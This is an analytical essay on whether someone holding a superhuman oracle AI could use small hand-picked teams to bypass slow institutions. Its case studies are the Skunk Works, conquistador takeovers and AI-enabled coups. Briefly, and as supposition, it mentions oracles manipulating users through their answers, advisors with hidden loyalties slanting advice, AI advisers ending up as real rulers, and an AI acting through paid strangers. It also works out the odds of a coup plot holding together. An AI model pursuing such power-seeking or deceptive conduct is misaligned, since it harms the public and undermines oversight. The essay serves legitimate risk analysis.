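# Small Elite Teams as a Way Around Slow Institutions for the Holder of a Superhuman AI Advisor

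## What a superhuman advisor would need from people, and what the Skunk Works did

An oracle AI answers questions and takes no other action. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, present the design as a way to restrain a potentially dangerous system, and their main worry is that the system might still manipulate its users through its answers. Suppose instead that an oracle honestly gives whoever controls it better advice than any human expert. The owner would have excellent plans but no more people than before to do the work, such as cutting metal and signing purchase orders.

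A superhuman advisor is an oracle AI that answers questions and makes plans better than any human expert. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), such a system can influence the world only through its user. An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as writing and running software, so it supplies labour as well as advice. The distinction is blurry in practice. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it can either control its own work or access an environment. Controlling its work means breaking a goal into parts, checking partial results, revising the plan and deciding when to stop. An environment is something like a set of files or a database, which the oracle can inspect and often alter. A superhuman advisor probably needs the first ability to make long plans, but it cannot change anything outside itself. Many deployed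 systems have both abilities, so the pure advisor is an artificial case. It is still useful because it separates the effects of good advice from those of cheap machine labour.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) observes that access to an oracle is a potentially powerful resource. The most its holder could want from it is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the term a mainly military reading, though it also includes questions about non-violent routes such as extreme persuasion. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Manhattan Project as a near-example,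 since for a short time only the United States had atomic bombs. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, replied that the country might have dominated the world that way, but that any small group inside the project would have found it hard. The physicists, for instance, knew how to make the weapon but did not have an air force.

Most plans would be more ordinary than that, and the natural way to carry them out is to hand them to an organisation that already has the people. But large organisations are slow, often for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the plan. American military aircraft programmes of the 1950s are good examples. According to *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things* (Dean, 2026), Richard Bissell, the CIA official who ran the U-2 spy plane programme, reckoned that under the Air Force every design change would have needed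 approval from Wright Field (the service's engineering centre), a couple of laboratories, the budget office and the regulations office. He put the Air Force's equivalent of a monthly progress report at an inch thick. A superhuman advisor could draft such a report quickly, but officials would still have to read it. Federal procurement rules called for public, competitive bidding at each step. Two bodies sharing a project could also argue about control for months, as the CIA and the Air Force did in 1955 until the president settled it.

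A bypass is a way of carrying out a plan without the institution that would normally do it. The holder of an advisor could hand-pick a small team, hire contractors, or buy what the plan requires on the open market. The hand-picked team has the most famous history. A skunkworks team is a small, largely autonomous group that works outside the normal procedures of its parent organisation, the firm or agency that provides its people, equipment and suppliers. It usually also has a patron, someone with authority over the institution who funds the team and shields it from the normal rules. The term "skunkworks" comes from the Skunk Works, a unit of the aircraft maker Lockheed whose reputation for speed began with two aircraft.

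### The XP-80

In June 1943 the US Army wanted a jet fighter quickly because Germany was close to having one. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's chief research engineer, promised a prototype in 180 days. According to Johnson's memoir, quoted in Good Science Project's *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* (2024), he asked General Frank Carrol on 8 June when a contract would come. Carrol answered that a letter of intent would be ready at 1:30 that afternoon, that a plane left for Lockheed's home in Burbank at two, and that the 180 days would run from then.

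Lockheed had no spare capacity because its plants were building around 28 aircraft a day for the war, and its chairman, Robert Gross, doubted that anything would come of the jet. Michigan Engineering (2016) recounts that Gross offered what help he could but told Johnson to find his own engineers, production people and space. Johnson took 22 engineers from around the company, all of whom he had worked with and trusted. He bought out a small machine shop for its tools, set up a separate purchasing department and raised a circus tent next to the wind tunnel. Nine days after the go-ahead, two officers came to inspect a mock-up.

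The team finished the aircraft on day 143, a figure Waid confirms in *History in Two*, written for the Air Force's history office. How early that was is less clear, because Lockheed Martin, the firm's successor, has published two different deadlines. *The Skunk Works® Legacy* says 143 days was seven fewer than required, and *The P-80 Redefines Fast* also gives a deadline of 150 days. But an anniversary piece (Lockheed Martin, 2023) says the team finished 37 days ahead of schedule, which implies a deadline of 180 days. Johnson's memoir supports the longer deadline. The discrepancy doesn't change how fast the team worked, but it is a reason for some caution about Lockheed Martin's accounts of its own history.

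The team was also larger than in the popular version of the story, which leaves out the production staff. The Los Angeles Times' *TOP SECRET* lists 105 production people and 23 engineers, about 130 in all. They worked in a draughty building through flu season, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that up to half of them were out sick at any one time.

The XP-80 first flew on 8 January 1944, 214 days after 8 June, rather than on day 143. During a test on 18 November, the air inlet ducts had collapsed and damaged the engine, a British design that Lockheed could not make. According to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*, the replacement came out of the prototype of a British jet, the de Havilland Vampire, and did not reach the test site in California until 28 December. New ducts had arrived by then, but the team had to wait about six weeks for an engine from another company's factory.

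The clearest time saving was administrative. Lockheed received the formal contract on 16 October, four months after work had begun. If the 143 days did start on 8 June, the contract arrived on day 130. A team that waited for it would have been starting its drawings at about the time Johnson's people were finishing the aircraft. This saving required a general willing to issue a letter and a company willing to spend its own money on the basis of that letter, but no engineering talent.

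### The U-2

Eleven years later Johnson proposed an aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet, out of reach of its air defences. The Air Force rejected the idea as too unusual. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's internal history, describes how a group of scientists took it to President Eisenhower instead. Eisenhower approved it on condition that it stay clear of the Defense Department's bureaucracy and the rivalries among the armed services. The CIA took on the job, with a good deal of help from the Air Force. Johnson promised to have the aircraft flying by August 1955, eight months after the start. The prototype of a competing Air Force design, the Bell X-16, was due in the spring of 1956 at the earliest.

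Between 29 November and 3 December 1954 Johnson pulled 25 engineers off other Lockheed projects, and he could not tell their supervisors why. The project staff later grew to 81, according to the CIA's *Developing the U-2*, a less redacted chapter of the same history. The working week began at 45 hours and soon rose to 65. Dean puts the figure closer to a hundred once the project was fully running. The team could stay small partly because its members worked overtime. At 65 hours a week, 81 people worked as many hours as about 130 people would at 40.

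Johnson again started without a contract. A 1949 law allowed the director of the CIA, alone among government employees, to commit federal money without vouchers, so the agency could skip competitive bidding and Lockheed didn't have to run a public tender for each batch of supplies. A letter contract followed on 22 December and the formal one on 2 March 1955. Lockheed needed cash in between, and *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) reports that Bissell wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and posted it to Johnson's home.

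The contract set a price of $22.5 million for 20 aircraft, not counting engines, which the Air Force supplied. The final bill, including a profit of nearly $2 million for Lockheed, was $18,977,597, about 16 percent less than the contract price. Dean puts the surplus higher, at $4 million to $5 million, and says Johnson used it, along with leftover parts, to build five more aircraft at no charge.

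The cost was low partly because Johnson's team adapted an aircraft that Lockheed, a large company, had already developed. The CIA's historians write that only the wings and tail were new, and that Lockheed made the rest on the tooling for its F-104 fighter. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2, doubts this in comments that appear alongside Richelson's, because a change of engine had also forced a change to the rear fuselage. Even on his view, the team was adapting an existing aircraft. The CIA also specified what the aircraft had to do and let Lockheed decide how to achieve it, whereas the Air Force would normally have set detailed technical requirements. Johnson agreed that this would save a lot of money.

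Johnson had promised in writing that the first U-2 would fly by 2 August 1955, and he delivered the plane on 25 July. It took off by accident on 1 August, while the pilot was testing the controls in a high-speed taxi run. The first planned flight came on 4 August, two days after the deadline, and the official one, with guests, on 8 August.

### Johnson's rules

Johnson wrote down his working methods as rules. Libarynth's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works (aka. "Kelly's Rules")*, which reproduces a Lockheed page, traces the rules to the XP-80 and dates their formal adoption to the early 1950s. An engineer who joined the U-2 project in December 1954 received a list of ten rules. The later list has 14. *Kelly Johnson's Rules* gives them in full and warns that the wording has changed over the years. Most of them can be understood as removing a particular source of delay.

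Under Rule 1, the programme manager has practically complete control and reports to a division president or higher, so other departments can't veto his decisions. Johnson thought this was the hard part for a company, because the head of such a shop has to be free to "tear down long-established empires". He had particular trouble with purchasing. The Skunk Works got its own buyers, and Johnson kept engineers out of purchasing because they would want the perfect part whether or not the aircraft needed it.

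Rule 2 calls for small project offices in the military as well as in industry. If the military's office is large, a few dozen engineers can spend their days answering a few hundred officials. On the U-2, Johnson had one contact, Bissell, who could settle a question in one telephone call. The related Rule 12 calls for close daily contact and mutual trust instead of correspondence.

The third rule, the best known, restricts the number of people connected with the project "in an almost vicious manner", to between 10 and 25 percent of normal staffing. Reducing the need for communication matters more here than saving wages. A group of 100 people has 4,950 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a group of 25 has 300, so cutting the staff to a quarter removes about 94 percent of those pairs. Rule 13 keeps outsiders away from the project. Rule 14 requires rewards for good work that don't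 depend simply on how many people someone supervises, which removes a manager's usual reason for hiring.

Three of Johnson's rules cover paperwork. Rule 4 calls for a very simple system of drawings that engineers can change easily. This worked because Johnson kept his designers within 50 feet of the assembly line. When a part would not fit, the engineers called the mechanics over to the drafting tables, agreed on a fix and pencilled it onto the drawing, so problems that might have taken days or weeks took hours to solve. Rule 5 keeps reports to a minimum but requires a thorough record of important work; the monthly report on the U-2 ran to about five pages. Under rule 10, the customer and the contractor agree on the specification before the contract, including a list of the military requirements the contractor does not intend to meet and why, so they have that argument before anyone has built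 anything.

The remaining rules deal with money and checking. Rule 7 lets the contractor seek bids from suppliers by commercial methods, rule 8 gives basic inspection to those suppliers so that nobody repeats it, and rule 9 lets the contractor test its own aircraft in flight. Rule 11 requires the customer to pay on time, so that the contractor does not have to borrow to fund government work. Unlike the others, which remove controls, rule 6 adds a monthly review of costs, including the projected cost to completion.

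It is hard to know how much any single rule contributed. Nobody built a second U-2 under normal procedures for comparison, and most of the testimony comes from Johnson, his company and the agency that hired him. Johnson complained that others very seldom followed the formula, so there are few independent trials. The rules also depend heavily on people outside the team. About half of them need the customer's consent. For example, a team cannot decide by itself to send five pages to an office that requires an inch-thick document.

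The rules on the list shorten the time between a decision and the finished part, but almost none of them seem to improve an engineer's judgment. A superhuman advisor would improve the decision and leave the rest of the process as it was. The two ought to work well together, which is much of the attraction of combining them.

### One-off tasks and volume tasks

Building the XP-80 was a one-off task, meaning one that is finished when a single design, or a few units, works. A volume task succeeds only if people make, staff or operate something in large numbers. The U-2 was also a one-off task, though one of the larger ones. Its contract called for 20 aircraft between July 1955 and November 1956, or a little more than one a month. Lockheed's ordinary plants in 1943 would have built that many in less than a day, although they made different aircraft and had a wartime workforce.

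After the XP-80 prototype, the Army ordered two copies of a larger version, and Johnson's unit delivered them in 132 days. By Johnson's count, the family that followed, including a two-seat trainer, came to more than 6,000 aircraft. At that rate, 6,000 would have taken about 1,085 years. This estimate is far too high, since much of the 132 days went on design and later copies go faster, but even at a hundred times the rate they would have taken nearly eleven years. The Skunk Works went on to other aircraft, including the A-12 and the F-117, that only a few people could have designed but many more had to build.

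The dispute over small teams depends largely on this distinction. If the advisor's plan ends in a working prototype or a proof, Johnson's record is encouraging, and a better plan might make it more so. If the plan needs a thousand aircraft, or a trained nurse in every district, his record is much weaker evidence that a small team would succeed. Software is hard to classify because copying a program costs almost nothing, so one working version can serve any number of users, at least until they need support staff and data centres. Many ambitious plans contain both kinds of task. A new vaccine may begin with a few people in a laboratory, but somebody then has to fill the vials and give the injections, and a team of 130 people working 65 hours a week could do only a small part of that.

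## The case that a small team with superhuman advice is enough

The holder of a superhuman advisor could ask it for the best plan that 50 people could carry out, rather than one that takes thousands of nurses. For example, a vaccine that comes in the post as a pill needs nobody to inject it, although somebody still has to make the pills. If an advisor could often redesign work in this way, many volume tasks would become more like one-off tasks, and the record of Lockheed's Skunk Works would be relevant to far more of them.

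The case for the small team has three steps. First, good plans are scarcer than labour, because people, tools and parts are mostly for sale, while hardly anyone can tell in advance which of a hundred promising projects will work. Second, a few excellent people can carry out a good plan, as Johnson's engineers did. Third, one decisive success brings in money, allies or equipment for a bigger attempt, so the team can start out smaller than its final aim requires. These ideas come mostly from writing about AI systems that act for themselves, so not all of this carries over to an advisor.

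The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* quote a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the fairly small increase in brain size and complexity that gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answers that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such result. This is a fair objection to the idea that power rises smoothly with intelligence. It does less damage to the case for small teams, which only requires the advisor's plans to be enough better than competitors' plans to make up for the team's shortage of people.

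### Picking 50 people out of 100,000

Suppose ability at some kind of work follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits adult height fairly well. The top fraction p of candidates then averages φ(z)/p standard deviations above the mean, where z is the cut-off that only a fraction p exceeds and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that cut-off. For the best 50 of 100,000 candidates, p is 0.0005, z is 3.29 and φ(z) is 0.00178, so they average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The best 5,000 average about 2.1 and the best 50,000 about 0.8. If the candidates were men with an average height of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, the tallest 50 would average about 200 centimetres, the tallest 5,000 about 189 and the tallest 50,000 about 181.

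These figures assume that whoever is choosing can see ability perfectly. In practice they judge it from test scores, interviews and references. If those measures have a correlation of r with real ability, and both follow the bell curve, each figure shrinks to r times its value.

| People chosen from 100,000 | Perfect selection | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
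| 50,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Poor selection hurts a small team most, because a small team has the most to gain from good selection. Johnson avoided much of the problem by choosing engineers he had already worked with. A superhuman advisor might help a leader who doesn't know the candidates do nearly as well, if it had records of their past work. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 would add about 1.1 standard deviations to a team of 50, but only about 0.2 to an organisation of 50,000, so this use of advice favours small teams.

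The best people also have to be willing to join. If only one candidate in ten would accept, the pool shrinks from 100,000 to 10,000, and the average ability of the best 50 falls from 3.6 to 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. Rare specialities have even smaller pools, and the best five of 200 people average only about 2.3. Losing the best 50 of its 100,000 people would lower the parent organisation's mean ability by less than 0.002 standard deviations, though a few of the 50 may have been doing work that nobody else there could do.

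### When one mistake spoils the product

A higher average level of skill is not always worth much, because in some kinds of work an employer can hire more people instead. Two slow apple pickers, for example, can do the work of one fast one. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes a kind of production where extra workers can't make up for lower skill. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction.

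In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that worker's task. A q of 0.95 might mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where k is capital, α sets how much extra capital adds, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everything goes right. The important part is the product in the brackets. Skills multiply, so small differences between people compound along the chain.

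If 20 people each have one task and any mistake ruins the result, the project has an 82 percent chance of success when each person is 99 percent reliable. That chance falls to 36 percent when each is 95 percent reliable, and to about 12 percent when each is 90 percent reliable. An interviewer could easily miss the difference between a 99 percent reliable engineer and a 95 percent reliable one, but a team made up of the former is more than twice as likely to succeed.

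Kremer's equation implies that the advisor can help by shortening the plan as well as by choosing staff, because a plan with fewer tasks has fewer places to go wrong. If the advisor can replace a 40-task plan with a 20-task plan that achieves the same result, a team whose workers each have a 95 percent chance of doing a task correctly goes from a 13 percent chance of success to 36 percent, without anyone becoming more skilful.

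The same multiplication explains why it helps to put the best people together. If 40 workers, half of them at 99 percent and half at 95 percent, are split into two teams of 20 with an equal mix, each team succeeds 54 percent of the time, for an average of 1.08 successes. If all the best workers are in one team, the average rises to 1.18. The gain is larger for someone who cares about only one project, whose chance of success rises from 54 percent to 82. Kremer shows that a competitive market would sort people this way by itself, because a firm whose other workers are good gains the most from one more good worker and so bids the most. When skill is hard to observe, the sorting is imperfect, so a well-advised recruiter can find good people in mediocre teams.

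The rule that numbers can't replace quality applies within a single chain of tasks, but Kremer's model lets firms run as many chains as they like. Four separate teams of 95 percent workers have an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds, slightly better than a single team of 99 percent workers, but they need 80 people instead of 20. Leaving capital aside, the better workers in the model would earn about 2.3 times as much, so the elite team would still be cheaper, costing about as much as 46 ordinary workers. But a rich institution with many average staff can match the elite team's odds, as long as its teams fail independently and somebody can tell which result is good.

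Large organisations can also reduce errors by checking work. Suppose workers get 95 percent of tasks right, and an inspector catches 80 percent of their mistakes in time to fix them. Each task then comes out right 99 percent of the time, and the 20-person project's chance of success is back at 82 percent, compared with 36 percent without the inspector. If the workers got 99 percent of tasks right, removing the same inspection would lower the project's chance of success from 96 percent to 82 percent. That is still a real loss, but a patron in a hurry might accept it.

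Checking procedures exist largely because big groups can't rely on selecting good people. If a project has 1,000 tasks and all of them must succeed, each task needs a 99.98 percent chance of success for the project to have an 82 percent chance, and nobody can hire 1,000 people that reliable. So the organisation adds reviews, second signatures and test reports, which take time. A small team can skip many of these because it has fewer tasks and better people, but it will need them if it grows to thousands.

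Kremer built the model to explain differences in wages and national income, and he did not test it on project teams. His evidence consists of patterns that fit the theory, such as secretaries at major law firms earning more than those at local ones, and he grants that each pattern may have other causes. The model also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but a bad plan makes everybody fail together, however skilled they are. A superhuman advisor should be best at preventing that kind of failure, which is probably the best reason to expect advice and hand-picking to work well together.

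### Three conquests as precedents

The argument so far explains how a small team might finish one difficult project, but not how it could turn that success into something larger. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) gives three examples from the early sixteenth century in which a few hundred or a thousand Europeans defeated much larger states within a few years. He says that he is not a historian, and that by "successful" he means only that the conquerors got what they wanted.

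Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and absorbed the survivors. An uprising drove him out of the capital in 1520 with heavy losses. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and seized the emperor, who had come to meet him under a promise of peace. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture for Portugal the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons than he did.

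Better weapons were part of the explanation, but Kokotajlo doubts they were all of it. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use all his equipment and then gone home, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He thinks the Europeans also had strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. Pizarro had Cortés's example to copy, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. The Portuguese had spent about a century taking ports along the African coast.

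Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors is the closest thing to a historical argument that good plans are the scarce input. He suggests picturing a conflict between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than one between humans and robots. In his version, the advisers end up as the real rulers. The holder of an honest oracle would hope to avoid that ending, but the earlier events would be much the same. The argument also depends on his tentative assumption that superior intelligence could substitute for the conquistadors' experience.

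Disease is the most common objection. A reader pointed out that Europeans brought infections that people in the Americas had no resistance to, and that these caused most of the deaths. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro, mainly by creating chaos they could exploit. But smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor and then fled the city, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories. This reply is reasonable for Mexico but weaker for Peru, where an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire before Pizarro met its ruler, and no adviser can arrange those conditions.

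Another objection is that Kokotajlo picked famous winners. He answers that three such conquests from one small region in one short period are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there was no long list of failures against similar targets. He also says he knew only of Cortés and Pizarro when he began writing, predicted a third case from about the same time, and found Afonso when he looked for one. That is a point in his favour, but someone who searches for a successful conqueror will tend to find one. The Portuguese achieved little by force in China or Japan, and the Spanish had a much harder time with the Maya, who had no single emperor to capture. Kokotajlo is also too generous in writing that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, since Afonso's attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year.

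The objection about local allies matters more for small teams. Many peoples in Mexico and Peru were already looking for help against a stronger neighbour when the Spaniards arrived. The Tlaxcalans, who supported Cortés after he fled the capital, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. When a rebel Inca ruler besieged Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards there probably survived only because their Andean allies grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000. For years afterwards the Spanish governed mostly through existing local rulers and systems of tribute. Kokotajlo counts winning these allies as part of the conquistadors' diplomatic skill, and it may have been, but the allies were also using the Spaniards.

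On either reading, the Spaniards did not supply most of the labour. Cortés's few hundred men had the plan and some unusual equipment, but they made up about 1 percent of his side at the final siege, and tens of thousands of other people did the fighting. That supports the idea that a small group with good advice can direct a large effort, but it does not show that the small group was enough on its own. Cortés needed local institutions that could raise armies for him. Kokotajlo said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed after he read more of the history.

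His cases do show how one success can provide the resources for the next. Cortés began with 500 men, and two years later he had at least 80,000. But the odds fall when a team needs several successes in a row. If each stage multiplies its resources by ten, a team needs three stages to grow a budget of $1 million to $1 billion. With an 82 percent chance at each stage, it gets through all three 55 percent of the time. With a 36 percent chance, it does so less than 5 percent of the time. A team that can survive a failure and try again, as Cortés did in 1520, has much better odds. But growth of this kind tends to slow down. Conquest has usually brought conquerors more resources, yet no empire has ever covered the world.

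In a comment on the essay, another reader asked why such takeovers are so rare now. He suggested, among other reasons, that a leading power might punish the attempt and that people in powerful positions may not want to take the risk. The Incas also did not know what had happened in Mexico, whereas a government can now read about a coup or a hostile takeover abroad on the day it happens. An advisor could plan around some of this, but anyone who tried the same trick a second time would usually face opponents who knew about the first.

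### Paid strangers and the leading project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that an AI with no body could still act on the physical world by paying strangers and commercial suppliers to do ordinary jobs. None of them would need to know what the jobs were for.

Yudkowsky was describing an AI that pursues its own goals, but his argument applies fairly well to an advisor. The owner can send the messages and pay the bills, which is slower than having an AI do it but takes no great skill. The argument applies less well to large undertakings. In his account, the strangers' errands lead to a new technology powerful enough to do the remaining work, so people only have to complete a one-off task. If no such technology exists, or if it takes years of experiments to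 get right, the owner has to pay strangers for every later step too.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if machine intelligence improves quickly enough once it nears human level, the first project to reach that level may be far ahead by the time the second does. He compares the likely gap between projects to the years or decades between different countries' first nuclear weapons and rockets. In a fast enough takeoff, a lead of a few months might be decisive. He also warns that an oracle (a question-answering AI) could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage even if it worked exactly as intended.

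It would be a mistake to cite him for the view that a tiny group would probably win. According to a reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), he expected the successful project to be well funded. His argument also concerns how many people build the leading AI, and a small project could still need a great many people to carry out its later plans. The abilities he thinks would make an AI powerful include strategy and technology research, which an oracle could provide as answers, but also hacking and economic productivity, which require somebody to do the work.

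Critics doubt that one project would get so far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarises their usual objection that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that a single project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. He used historical cases to argue that a project could gain a decisive lead even if progress were gradual. He later added a note saying that he had found a big mistake in the argument while writing a reply to his critics, and he never published the improved version he had promised. So the case for a decisive lead still depends mostly on a fast takeoff. This matters to the holder of an advisor because a better plan is worth much less once competitors have advisors that are nearly as good.

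### Which parts of a coup need only advice

A small group that seized control of a government would get the labour of the whole state at once, so a single success there would change the most. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse the risk that one person or a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors worry mainly that AI could make those people unnecessary.

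Much of the danger they describe comes from AI that does work. If AI systems loyal to a single leader replaced soldiers and civil servants, the leader would no longer have to persuade anyone to follow an illegal order. An advisor cannot remove that need, because it cannot stand guard or process a permit. Another danger they describe is hidden loyalties, where a developer or an intruder builds AI systems that seem to serve an institution but secretly serve someone else. Most of that danger also depends on the institution letting the systems act on its behalf. An advisor with a hidden loyalty could still pose a serious problem by slanting its answers to officials who trusted it, but the officials would have to carry out the bad advice themselves.

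The report's third concern, that a few people might have sole access to the most powerful capabilities, is partly about advice. Strategic planning is the clearest example, since a plan is useful as soon as somebody reads it. Persuasion is partly advice, such as drafting a speech for a leader, and partly labour, such as holding separate conversations with millions of voters. Cyber operations and weapons development also combine ideas with a great deal of skilled work, which very large numbers of AI systems do in the report's scenario. This labour is not evidence that advice alone is enough, even though the group at the top is just as small.

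With advice alone, the plotters would have a better plan for an old-fashioned coup but would still need other people, and Kremer's multiplication now lowers their chances. If a plot collapses when any one participant refuses or reports it, and each is 99 percent likely to go along, a plot that needs 20 people holds together 82 percent of the time and one that needs 200 holds together 13 percent of the time. Real coups can survive some refusals, and a very good advisor might find a plan that needed fewer people or choose them better. But it could not remove the need for other people entirely, as an AI workforce might. Davidson and his colleagues recommend, among other safeguards, that no small group should have sole access to the most capable systems. That would also help against plotters with a purely advisory AI, since a legislature or court with an equally good advisor would be more likely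 to anticipate the plan.

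## The case that slow institutions still set the pace

Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the serious consequences of failing to modernise it are well known. A superhuman advisor could write an excellent plan for replacing the equipment, but the main obstacle is probably getting a large institution to change while the planes keep flying. The example fits poorly with the case for the small team, which assumes that good plans are scarce.

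The example comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter of the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They are the best-known defenders of the view that institutions will set the pace of AI's effects. The newsletter takes its name from their essay (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed most people's lives but took decades to do so.

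### Why electricity took so long

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, a discovery passes through several stages before it has much effect. Researchers invent a new AI method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms decide whether to adopt them. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through society, may then require firms to reorganise and legislatures to pass new laws. A superhuman advisor could speed up invention enormously and help develop products. It would do less for adoption and diffusion, where the delay comes from other people's habits and rules.

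Kapoor and Narayanan cite Paul David's finding that the benefits of electrifying factories hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Owners who simply electrified their factories gained little. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole layout around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

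An advisor could have saved some of the 40 years by telling the owners about production lines at the start. But Kapoor and Narayanan think firms could only work out the new methods by experimenting, and even an owner with a perfect plan would have had to rebuild a working factory and retrain its staff. A newcomer with no old factory would have had an easier time, which is part of the appeal of a bypass.

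Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an advisor could not learn it by reading. People learn it by trying things, which is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving developers could add at each step. People may also not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's faults, a further source of delay that Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

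Some of this slowness protects people. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the condition. An honest superhuman advisor would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a hospital that receives the advisor's plan from a stranger can't tell it apart from a bad plan presented confidently without testing it, and the tests take as long as they did before.

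People can also have good advice and not use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours involved it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use has grown a great deal since then. The holder of a superhuman advisor would not hesitate to use it, but would still have to deal with suppliers, customers and officials who hesitate to use AI.

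Kapoor and Narayanan also separate capability, the ability to solve a given task correctly, from power, the ability to change one's environment. They criticize Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for mixing the two in his definition of "powerful AI", which includes both proving unsolved theorems and ordering materials or giving directions to people. A superhuman advisor has capability but almost no power of its own, so the power its answers bring depends on what its holder can get other people to do.

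This view predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities advance quickly, so rapid progress in AI does not count against it. The two restated it with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more than capability to set the pace. In the 2025 guide to their essay, the two had accepted that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems came to improve themselves.

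They concede in a 2026 essay on AI risks that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Someone breaking into a computer system, for example, doesn't need its owner's cooperation. Their case for slow effects therefore applies mostly to building and running things, and is less reassuring about the kind of seizure of power that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. On misuse, they argue instead that defenders can use the same tools and that society can invest in withstanding attacks.

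### One team against the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work broadly, and much less from better research ideas. If they are right, an advisor is the less valuable kind of AI, since it supplies no labour. But their argument concerns the whole economy, and one team can get rich from an idea that adds very little to world output.

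The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years against the stronger claim that a small team with a very good AI could outgrow everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of that scenario, which he likens to the plot of a super-villain comic book. The team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. It must then become better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at innovating, while everyone else, including other AIs, is also innovating and guarding against theft.

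Hanson's main objection is that progress rarely depends on one secret. He argues that most economic progress does not come from basic research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes innovation as mostly many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes his later statement that single innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy. In *While I've written on this many times before*, Hanson grants that farming and industry may each have grown out of a single innovation, but even then large parts of the world grew together, not just the innovators.

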